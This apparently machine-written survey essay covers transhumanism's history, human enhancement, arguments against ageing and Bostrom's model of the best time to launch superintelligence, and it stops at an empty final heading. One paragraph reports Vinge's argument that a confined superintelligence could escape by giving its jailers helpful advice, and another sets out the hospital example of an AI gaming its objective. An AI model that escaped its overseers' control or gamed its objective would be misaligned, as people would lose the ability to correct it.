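# Transhumanism and AI: human enhancement and mind uploading as a route to safety or a source of risk

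## What transhumanism proposes and how it became tied to AI

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. The word also refers to a small international movement that grew up around magazines, conferences and email lists in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Its members range from libertarians to social democrats, and they disagree about which technologies will work, how soon, and how dangerous the results might be, but they share an attitude to human nature. Max More, the philosopher who wrote the modern movement's first definition of transhumanism, describes human nature in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* as one point on an evolutionary path and argues that people owe it no loyalty.

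Artificial intelligence entered the discussion early as both a hope and a threat, since a machine more capable than any human might deliver what transhumanists want, but might also kill everyone first.

### Four aims

Transhumanists call what people might eventually become "posthuman". Posthumans, as More describes them, would be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, far more able in body and mind, and with emotions adjusted to their liking, such as more joy and less anger. That description combines several wishes, and a person can hold one without the others.

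People who want longer lives mainly want to stop ageing. Someone who did not age could still drown or be hit by a bus.

Greater ability means improved strength, senses, memory and reasoning. Reasoning is the most relevant of these to AI. Making living or future humans considerably more intelligent by biological or technical means is usually called intelligence amplification.

The British philosopher David Pearce makes the most far-reaching proposal for improving mood. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he argues for abolishing suffering in humans and other animals, at first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering.

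The last aim, the freedom to alter one's own body, is called morphological freedom. It concerns who decides whether to make such changes, so a person with no interest in implants or new genes can still defend other people's freedom to get them.

The wishes for longer life and greater intelligence can lead to different views on when advanced AI should be built. Either could be achieved without the other. People who want advanced AI soon for transhumanist reasons tend to be thinking of lifespan, while those who would rather wait until humans are more capable are thinking of intelligence.

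### From Huxley to the World Transhumanist Association

In 1923 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), credits Haldane's bestselling essay with setting off a chain of similar speculation. The name came later, from the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO. Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future in February 1951, gave it the name transhumanism and used the sketch in a lecture that year, according to Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*. (Some academic articles date the word to 1927, an error that *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) corrects.)

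Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism* argued that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity. He hoped to change this through education, a better social environment, limits on population growth and techniques of spiritual development, and did not mention thinking machines. He wanted the species to transcend itself with "man remaining man". Later transhumanists often dropped that condition. Max More, for example, expects people to become something the word "human" no longer accurately describes. Huxley was also a eugenicist, which Dunér discusses in part of her book. Transhumanism has been associated with eugenics ever since, and for good reason. In the United States alone, the authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Transhumanists today condemn such programmes and want individuals to choose for themselves.

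Max More came to the word independently, and says Huxley's earlier use came to light only years later. In 1988 he and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy*, named for a playful opposite of entropy. Two years later More published an essay that defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies whose goal is to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, through science and technology and under "life-promoting principles and values". Dunér calls the newer movement "transhumanism 2.0" and argues that a vision that took shape in Huxley's mind later came to be shared by many people.

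Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in early 1998. They wanted to bring together transhumanists of all political views and, in part, to shed a reputation for cultishness. Twenty-two people drafted a declaration the same year. Bostrom announced it by email that April in *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998), where he also revised his one-sentence definition of transhumanism. He had been saying that "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations", and he now added a forecast that technology will dramatically transform the human condition. A person can accept either claim without the other, and many people who fear AI accept only the forecast.

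*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), in the wording that Humanity+ adopted in 2009, lists reducing existential risks and preserving life and health as urgent priorities in a single sentence, without ranking them. Much of the later dispute over AI is about what to do if pursuing one means delaying the other.

### The technologies at issue

Rejuvenation medicine would repair or slow the damage that builds up in ageing bodies, so that an old person's tissues work more like a young person's. Ordinary medicine treats heart disease, cancer and dementia one at a time. Age raises the risk of all three, so a treatment for ageing could in principle postpone them together.

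Genetic selection and editing act mostly on people not yet born. In embryo selection, parents choose which embryo to implant using genetic scores for disease risk or other traits. They can pick only from the variation among their own embryos, whereas editing changes the DNA itself.

A brain implant records from or stimulates the brain and exchanges signals with a computer. Paralysed people have used such implants to move a cursor by intending to move it. Transhumanists hope that later devices will give healthy people extra memory or a much faster connection to AI.

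Whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes the procedure as scanning the brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons, and running the result on a powerful computer.

An upload is a person, or apparent person, who runs as a whole brain emulation. "Apparent" leaves open whether the emulation is conscious. Two related ideas are easy to confuse with whole brain emulation, and the difference matters for safety. A partial emulation reproduces some useful workings of a brain but not a whole person. Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, uses methods based on the brain's without copying any individual.

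### Treatment and enhancement

Enhancement means raising a capacity beyond what health requires, while therapy restores or protects health. The difference can be clear with eyesight. Replacing a clouded lens is therapy because it restores normal sight. An implant that let someone with perfect eyes see infrared light would be enhancement.

A drug that slowed ageing is much harder to classify as treatment or enhancement. A healthy sixty-year-old who took it would have no diagnosis, and everyone ages, so the drug looks like enhancement. But it would also lower the risk of heart disease and dementia, and doctors already prescribe blood-pressure tablets to people who feel well. The classification depends on whether one compares the person's health with that of other sixty-year-olds or with the body at its best.

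The line between healing and enhancement matters politically because the movement's opponents, whom Bostrom calls bioconservatives, accept medicine that heals but tend to oppose many uses that go further. Bostrom and several others have put more stress on whether an enhancement is useful only as an advantage over other people. Extra height helps only if others lack it, while a stronger immune system benefits its owner regardless and also benefits the people nearby. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* groups better cognition with the immune system, though a sharper mind also helps people win jobs and elections at someone else's expense.

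### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, engineering and strategy. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people generally, want it to pursue. This is hard because a system can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. A program told to raise a hospital's survival rate might do it by turning away the sickest patients. The hospital's managers can notice and correct that, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

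An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002. The definition includes cases where humanity loses its future without anyone dying, such as lock-in, in which one group's values or rule become practically impossible to change. Another worry is value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about as it grows or is altered. Value drift could equally affect an AI, an enhanced human or an upload, which is one reason enhancement alone does not settle the question of safety.

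### The people who connected the two subjects

In the mid-1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea that machines might surpass humans. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's 2005 history quotes the passage without this condition.

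In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that intelligence beyond the human level would arrive between 2005 and 2030. It would bring a "singularity", a point past which existing models of the future stop working. Vinge did not expect people to be able to keep a machine with that intelligence under control. He argued that confining it would fail, comparing it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and who, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, could give them helpful advice that would also allow an escape. Building in strict rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competition would favour versions without them.

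Vinge's essay also contains the clearest early link between AI and enhancement. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, very close connections between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called work on networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification", in contrast to AI, and thought it was very likely the easier route because nature has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He made this judgement before modern AI existed and offered little evidence for it beyond analogies from biology.

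The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the prospect to a far wider public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, arguing from exponential trends in computing and other technologies. He has also written about extending life, and expects people to merge with their machines. Bostrom defended genetic enhancement and called for urgent work against ageing, and he also placed superintelligence high on his 2002 list of existential risks. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) counted AI among the anticipated technologies that the movement should evaluate.

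Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, focused on what people now call alignment. He argued that simple rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots would have deadly unintended consequences, and proposed that an AI should instead work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect. These writers knew one another's work and often argued directly. On an email list in September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge and Yudkowsky, debated whether a human could understand a posthuman mind any better than an insect understands a human.

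### Why the order of arrival may matter

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of the dangers they would eventually bring. Several critics replied that a ban was unrealistic, would sacrifice great benefits, and might push the work underground or into less cautious countries. Vinge had also already concluded that competition would drive AI development whatever governments wanted, though people could still influence the starting conditions.

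Even if nobody can stop a technology, it may be possible to change which technologies come before it. Bostrom called this idea differential technological development in his 2002 paper on existential risk. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. The economist Robin Hanson had examined one case in *Extropy* in 1994, asking what would happen if uploads came first.

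Nobody knows the real probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that superintelligence built now carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that smarter researchers could cut this to 10 per cent. Suppose also that producing those researchers carries its own 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, perhaps through conflict between enhanced people and everyone else. Enhancement first then gives a 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. AI first gives 80 per cent, assuming that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from enhancement. If the risk from enhancement were above about 11 per cent, AI first would be the better choice.

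The sum also leaves out everyone who dies while the world waits. This omission matters a great deal on a person-affecting view, which gives moral weight only to effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The plan also assumes that someone can speed up one technology without speeding up its rival, which may be optimistic. Vinge observed that advances in AI often find uses in intelligence amplification, and vice versa.

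Some transhumanists want to develop AI before enhancing humans, because a superintelligence might end ageing in time for people now alive. Others want to make humans smarter first, so that more capable people can work on alignment. Supporters of whole brain emulation hope that a mind copied from a human would be easier to trust than one built from scratch. Others want people to merge with AI through brain implants so that they can keep up with it. Critics of all these approaches object that human beings are not the problem that needs fixing.

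## The case for ending disease, ageing and death

The case for ending ageing begins with the question of whether death harms the person who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought it could not, because nobody is left to suffer afterwards. Thomas Nagel gave the usual modern answer in his 1970 essay *Death*, arguing that dying is bad for people because it deprives them of the good things further life would have brought. He thought a loss could be bad even for someone who never notices it, and gave the example of an intelligent adult whom a brain injury leaves with the mind of a contented infant. The patient has no complaints, but most people would say something terrible has happened to him.

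Philosophers call this the deprivation account. The harm depends on what the person misses, so dying at 30 is usually much worse than dying at 90, and a death that only cuts short some weeks of agony may be no harm at all. The harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. A very old woman who dies of pneumonia in January has lost little if her heart would have failed by spring, but she has lost decades compared with a life in which she had never aged. Transhumanists think the second comparison is the one that matters.

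The Roman poet Lucretius pointed out that nobody mourns the time before they were born, even though they missed that too. Nagel replied that a person could have died later than she did but could hardly have been born centuries earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else.

Ageing is behind most deaths in rich countries. At 2023 death rates, about 86 per cent of people in high-income countries live to 65, up from 75 per cent in 1973, according to *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (2026). So roughly six in seven deaths come after 65, and few of those people would have died when they did if their bodies had still been like those of thirty-year-olds.

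Ageing is natural, but that is no reason to accept it. Smallpox was natural too, and for most of history a large share of children died of natural causes before they grew up. Nagel argued that death can be a misfortune even though it is normal for our species, because people do not experience their own lives as having a proper length, and the things they enjoy would go on being good if they lived longer. He was answering the subtler view that a limit normal for a whole species is no misfortune, just as blindness is no misfortune for a mole.

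If all this is right, societies should respond to ageing as they would to a disease that killed as many people, by paying for research, running trials and prescribing whatever works. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether ageing meets the medical definition of a disease. The argument assumes that the extra years would be good ones, and it leaves out what the research would cost and how likely it is to succeed.

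### The Dragon-Tyrant

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) gave the argument its best-known form. A dragon demands human lives every evening, ten thousand at first and eventually a hundred thousand, and the victims are always old. After centuries of failed attacks, people stop fighting the dragon and organise the sacrifices instead. The king builds a railway to the dragon's mountain, clerks track whose turn it is, and the system consumes a seventh of the economy. When scientists propose a missile that could kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality replies that the finitude of life is a blessing. A small boy says he wants his granny back. The missile takes twelve years to build and kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late.

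The dragon stands for ageing, and many of the story's details are based on real ones. The kingdom spends a seventh of its economy on the dragon, the same share that America spent on health care when Bostrom wrote. The adviser's speech comes, mostly word for word, from Leon Kass, the bioethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. Bostrom put the real death toll at about 70 people a minute, or roughly 100,000 a day. At that rate, a one-year delay in finding a cure would mean more deaths than there were people in Canada.

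He still allowed for delay when haste might cause failure. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, and the king sends her away to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean about 146 million deaths. The extra week is therefore worth taking if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about half a percentage point.

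The story leaves out some of the difficulties of ending ageing. The dragon lives outside people's bodies, so killing it leaves them as they were, and the old people it eats are as vigorous as the young, so readers don't have to wonder whether the extra years would be worth living. The missile also works on the first try. Bostrom conceded that researchers did not agree that ending ageing was possible even in principle. The fable does establish that if somebody could remove ageing cleanly, being used to it would be a poor reason for keeping it.

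### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. One of their examples comes from a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent chose their existing service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

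The test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. If a critic thinks that raising it would make the world worse and that lowering it would not make the world better, the critic is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, one that no small change would improve. Most levels are not local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were, and the critic should explain why it is.

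In 2003 Kass's council published *Beyond Therapy*, in which it raised many worries about extending the healthy human lifespan and briefly wondered whether longevity had already gone too far. The council then wrote that it would not wish for shorter lives, but that it did not regard present lifespans as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord thought the council owed readers an argument for this position. It might have appealed to evolution, but natural selection favours reproduction rather than a good life, and it acted on people living in very different conditions. It might also have appealed to the upheaval in pensions and careers, which would be real, but most of it would happen only once and the benefit would last.

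A second version of the test takes such costs into account. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everyone's healthy life by ten years, and a drug that slows ageing would exactly cancel the loss. Most people would want the drug. Decades later the pollution clears, and everyone on the drug can now expect ten more healthy years than people ever had before. Anyone who thinks it would be absurd for them to take up heavy smoking to return to the old life expectancy has accepted that the ten extra years are worth having, despite the upheaval. It is hard to see why those years would have been worth less if the pollution had never come.

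The test cannot prove that a change is good, and critics sometimes have a good answer to it. For example, making everyone four inches taller would mean rebuilding doorways and cars for no obvious benefit, so average height may as well stay where it is. The test also concerns consequences, so someone who thinks a method is wrong in itself can ignore it. The philosopher Michael Sandel seems to pass the test, because he objects to parents' control over their children's traits and would apparently like them to have less control than they do now.

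A more important limit for transhumanists, which Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote, is that the test becomes less decisive as the proposed change gets larger, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The best length for a human life is unlikely to be exactly what it is today, but it could easily lie somewhere between 80 years and 1,000. The test therefore gives good support for adding a healthy decade to life, but much weaker support for abolishing ageing.

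### Being allowed to enhance and being obliged to

Even if longer lives would be good, it does not follow that anyone must live longer. Max More introduced the term morphological freedom in the early 1990s, and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg later defended it as a right. Sandberg argues that people with a right to their own bodies and a right to pursue happiness in their own way need to be able to change those bodies, because what they want from life may depend on it. He describes a negative right, meaning that other people must not interfere but do not have to pay for the changes.

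The same right protects people who refuse. A deaf person can turn down a hearing implant, and a ninety-year-old can turn down a rejuvenation drug. That protection could weaken if employers came to expect enhanced staff, since people who are legally free to refuse may be unable to afford losing work. The right also does not cover decisions about someone else's body, such as embryo selection.

In 2001 the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued for a principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. In his example, a couple having IVF has two embryos, one with a predisposition to asthma, and he thinks they should choose the other. He extended the principle to traits unrelated to disease, including intelligence. Bostrom and Ord note that he thought the obligation held even where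 society as a whole gained nothing. He did not want the state to enforce it.

Violating this duty by choosing the asthmatic embryo would not make any child worse off, because the child with asthma would otherwise never have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, it is therefore hard to explain what the parents did wrong, except by pointing to effects on other people. Critics also doubt that anyone can rank lives in this way, and disabled people have particular reason to distrust the ranking. None of these difficulties applies to an adult who wants a drug for her own ageing, because morphological freedom is enough to justify her choice.

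### Objections to very long lives

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. In a 1973 essay, he used the example of Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, since everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she refuses another dose. Williams held that people keep going because they have desires that give them a reason to be alive at all, such as finishing a book or seeing a child grow up. He thought those desires would run out over an endless life. Elina might gain new ones if her character changed enough, but he doubted that she would have any reason to care about the woman she was going to become.

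The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures, such as music and good food, do not wear out if they are well spaced. As for the change of character, people change enormously between the ages of ten and sixty, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for children. The better reply may be that Williams was arguing against a life that never ends. No treatment for ageing would provide one, since accidents would still kill people. People could also stop treatment, as Elina did. Williams himself thought death was an evil for anyone who still has desires of the kind he described, and many people still have them at 85.

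Kass thinks instead that knowing our time is short makes us take life seriously. In a passage quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?* (2015), he asks people to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) rejects both his certainty that mortality is a blessing and the transhumanists' certainty that it is not. It argues that human beings cannot know what an ageless existence would be like, so devoting themselves to engineering one is irrational. This is a fair point about abolishing ageing, but it has little force against ten more healthy years, because some people already reach 90 in good health and can describe it.

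Overcrowding depends on births as much as deaths. If nobody died and every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a founding generation of a billion people would grow towards a total of two billion but never pass it. With two children per couple, every generation would add another billion. Bostrom suggests that long-lived people might have children later and less often, use resources more efficiently, or eventually settle in space. Fertility in the European Union is already below 1.5 children per woman, so the first of these is plausible, but it would mean fewer children in the world. On a person-affecting view that wrongs nobody, while people who think new lives matter in themselves will see it as a loss.

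If old people never died, a society's ideas might also stop changing. There is some evidence for this in science. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found in 2019 that when a star researcher in the life sciences died early, newcomers began to publish more in that researcher's field, and the star's former collaborators published less. Retirement rules and fixed terms of office could also make room for newcomers, though they would be harder to impose on a ruler who never aged than on a professor. Rejuvenated brains might be less set in their ways, but nobody knows whether they would be.

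Of the harms that critics predict, unequal access is the most likely, since new treatments are usually expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that few people think the world would have been better without AIDS drugs or literacy, even though the expensive drugs did not reach everybody and for centuries only elites learned to read. They want any treatment accompanied by measures to spread it, such as public provision at an affordable price. Lifespans already differ widely by income. In the United States in 2014, women in the top 1 per cent by income lived ten years longer than women in the bottom 1 per cent, and for men the difference was almost fifteen years, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the pro-longevity non-profit Lifespan.io. A treatment for ageing could widen those gaps far more than an AIDS drug could, because rich people who stayed young would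 also go on accumulating money. This is a strong argument for public provision, but it would justify a ban only if governments could not be trusted to provide the treatment and the harm from the resulting gap outweighed the lives saved.

### Slower ageing and no ageing

Ending ageing and lengthening healthy life are very different goals, though they are often mentioned together. An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, which is close to the pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. The illustrative figures below start from a risk of 1 in 1,000 at age 30 and show the risk at later ages if it doubles every eight years, doubles every sixteen years, or stays constant.

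| Age | Normal ageing (deaths per 1,000 a year) | Ageing at half speed | No ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 62 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 78 | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| 94 | 256 | 16 | 1 |

Curing a disease lowers the numbers in the first column, but they still double with age. Even halving every risk at every age would add at most about eight years, because the risk would return to its old level one doubling later. Slowing ageing moves people to the middle column, where a 94-year-old faces the risk that a 62-year-old faces now. In the last column, people would live another thousand years on average, which is roughly where talk of thousand-year lives comes from. Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner against ageing, has claimed that some people now alive will live that long. *Ethics of a long life* (2024) calls such debates a distraction and insists that the biology of ageing does not aim to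 extend life radically.

People disagree about whether the modest goal can be kept apart from the radical one. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes a radio debate in which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair tried to reassure Kass that medicine could extend life only modestly, by perhaps 30 per cent. Kass answered that modest successes in science tend to lead to much bigger ones. De Grey thought Kass was right, although he wanted the result that Kass feared. By "escape velocity" he means the point at which each year of research improves treatments enough to add at least a year to the remaining life of people who are already old.

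The modest goal also better addresses the fear of a long decline. In 2014 the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote that he hoped to die at 75, because failing bodies and minds make the years after that a burden. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) responds with the biology of ageing, including the finding that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Researchers in this field hope to postpone the decline Emanuel describes, but medicine has not managed it so far. In high-income countries the share of life spent in good health fell from 86.2 per cent in 1990 to 84.6 per cent in 2023, according to figures in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*.

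### What has happened to life expectancy

For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years every decade. In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* that this pace had ended. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the world's longest-lived countries, plus the United States and Hong Kong. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains had slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong. According to Neuroscience News' *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, the longest-lived populations had gained an average of six and a half years since 1990, or a little over two years a decade.

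Olshansky's team estimated that only 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born now in the ten populations will reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8 and 4.4 per cent. Each further gain in life expectancy is also getting harder. Raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 per cent cut in deaths from all causes, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3 per cent cut.

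*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) also predicts slower progress for people born between 1939 and 2000, but attributes more than half of the slowdown to death rates under the age of five. Rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent, so much of the slowdown is not evidence of a biological ceiling in old age. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports steady gains over three decades in the western European regions with the highest life expectancy, of about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. Poorer-performing regions may have room to catch up, but even the leading regions' gains are well short of the twelve months a year that de Grey's escape velocity would require.

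None of these studies could detect the effect of a treatment for ageing, because there has not been one. De Grey accepted Olshansky's data but objected to the paper's title, which calls radical life extension "implausible" this century, though the paper says that its limits "are not brick walls for longevity". The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150. He told Lifespan.io that the paper did not change his mind, since both men had always agreed that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough. The data are strong evidence that ordinary medicine will not deliver what transhumanists want, but they cannot settle whether something else will.

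### The first trial of partial reprogramming

One candidate for that breakthrough, partial reprogramming, was tried in a human patient in 2026. Every cell in the body carries nearly the same DNA, and a cell's type depends on which genes are active. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes could turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell, which can become almost any type. Partial reprogramming stops this process early, with the aim that an old cell recovers some features of youth while remaining, say, a nerve cell.

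In 2020 Sinclair's laboratory used three of the four genes to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and restore some of their sight. Life Biosciences, a Boston company that he co-founded, then tested the method in rodents and monkeys, and on 9 June 2026 it announced that it had treated its first human participant. As Ledford (2026) explains in *World-first*, a harmless virus carries the three genes into cells at the back of the eye, and the genes switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn them off. The company left out the fourth gene because of its strong link to cancer, according to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*. About 18 people will take part, most of them with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. This first trial is mainly meant to test whether the treatment is safe.

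The main fears are still cancer and the possibility that cells left switched on for too long will lose their identity and stop working. The eye is a sensible place to start because complications there are less likely to kill the patient. Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher who is not hostile to the idea, told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high".

Improved sight would be wonderful for patients with glaucoma, but it would not show that anyone had become younger, because a nerve might regrow for reasons that have little to do with ageing elsewhere in the body. Treating a whole person would mean getting the dose right in every organ at once, and *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that anyone can do this without serious harm. Life Biosciences' chief scientific officer says the company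 is going "one age-related disease at a time" and is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation. At that pace, most people now in middle age will die before anyone finds out whether whole-body rejuvenation is possible, which is why some transhumanists look to AI to speed up the research.

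## The view that AI should come first because it could end ageing

A superintelligence might do centuries of medical research in a few years and find a cure for ageing, but it might also kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how high a risk of extinction people alive today should accept for a chance at the cure. On many assumptions, it is very high. The working paper surprised readers who knew him for his work on existential risk. In 2003 he had argued that, once future generations count, even very long delays to technology can be worth it if they make extinction less likely.

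### Surgery and Russian roulette

Opponents of rapid AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe, while nobody alive today is. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within some decades. He prefers to compare people today to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on things like how dangerous it is and whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

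Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in the paper, so he does not count the generations who would never be born, and he leaves an analysis that includes future people to later work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

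### The simple calculation

Suppose that people now alive have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and that launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The 40-year figure is global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rates of young adults. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08 per cent chance of dying in a given year. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at 0.07 per cent would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

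If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

The 33 per cent figure is the easier of the two to imagine. It means accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies immediately in exchange for 20 more years of life each. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Later versions of his model account for this reluctance.

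### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. Waiting lowers the risk from AI, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that a constant share of people, m₀, die each year before launch, and a much smaller share, m₁, after a successful one. The starting risk of catastrophe is p, and it shrinks at a steady rate r. Expected remaining life with a launch after t years is then

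E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p·e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect to have during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

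If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The values of m₀ and m₁ are 1/40, or 0.025, and 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. The bracket comes to 2.68 and its logarithm is 0.987. Dividing that by 0.105 gives 9.4 years, which matches the figure in Bostrom's table of waiting times. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and one more year of safety work would cut it by roughly another two percentage points. But the 2.5 per cent of people who would die during that year would each lose an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, a loss that also comes to about two percentage points.

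Bostrom also posted the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, where a reader found an error in that table. For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The selection below uses the corrected figure.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
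| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves fast, a short wait is enough, and if it does not improve at all, waiting does not make AI safer. The top row follows from the simple calculation, since even 95 per cent is below the 97 per cent threshold.

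These waits are probably too short, even for someone who accepts the rest of the argument. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die every year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The rates differ because most people die old, while in the model a child and a ninety-year-old have the same yearly risk of death. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, the best wait in the worked case is about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true answer would be a few years less, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

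The average also hides a conflict between young and old. In the worked case, using the illustrative death rates for normal ageing given earlier, a 30-year-old would do best to wait about 22 years before launch, and a 78-year-old just under two. Bostrom recognises this kind of conflict and says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories do, would make the best launch date earlier.

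Bostrom thinks the objection that old people have already had their share of life comes from the poor health and loneliness that often accompany old age, which a cure for ageing would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### What distant years are worth

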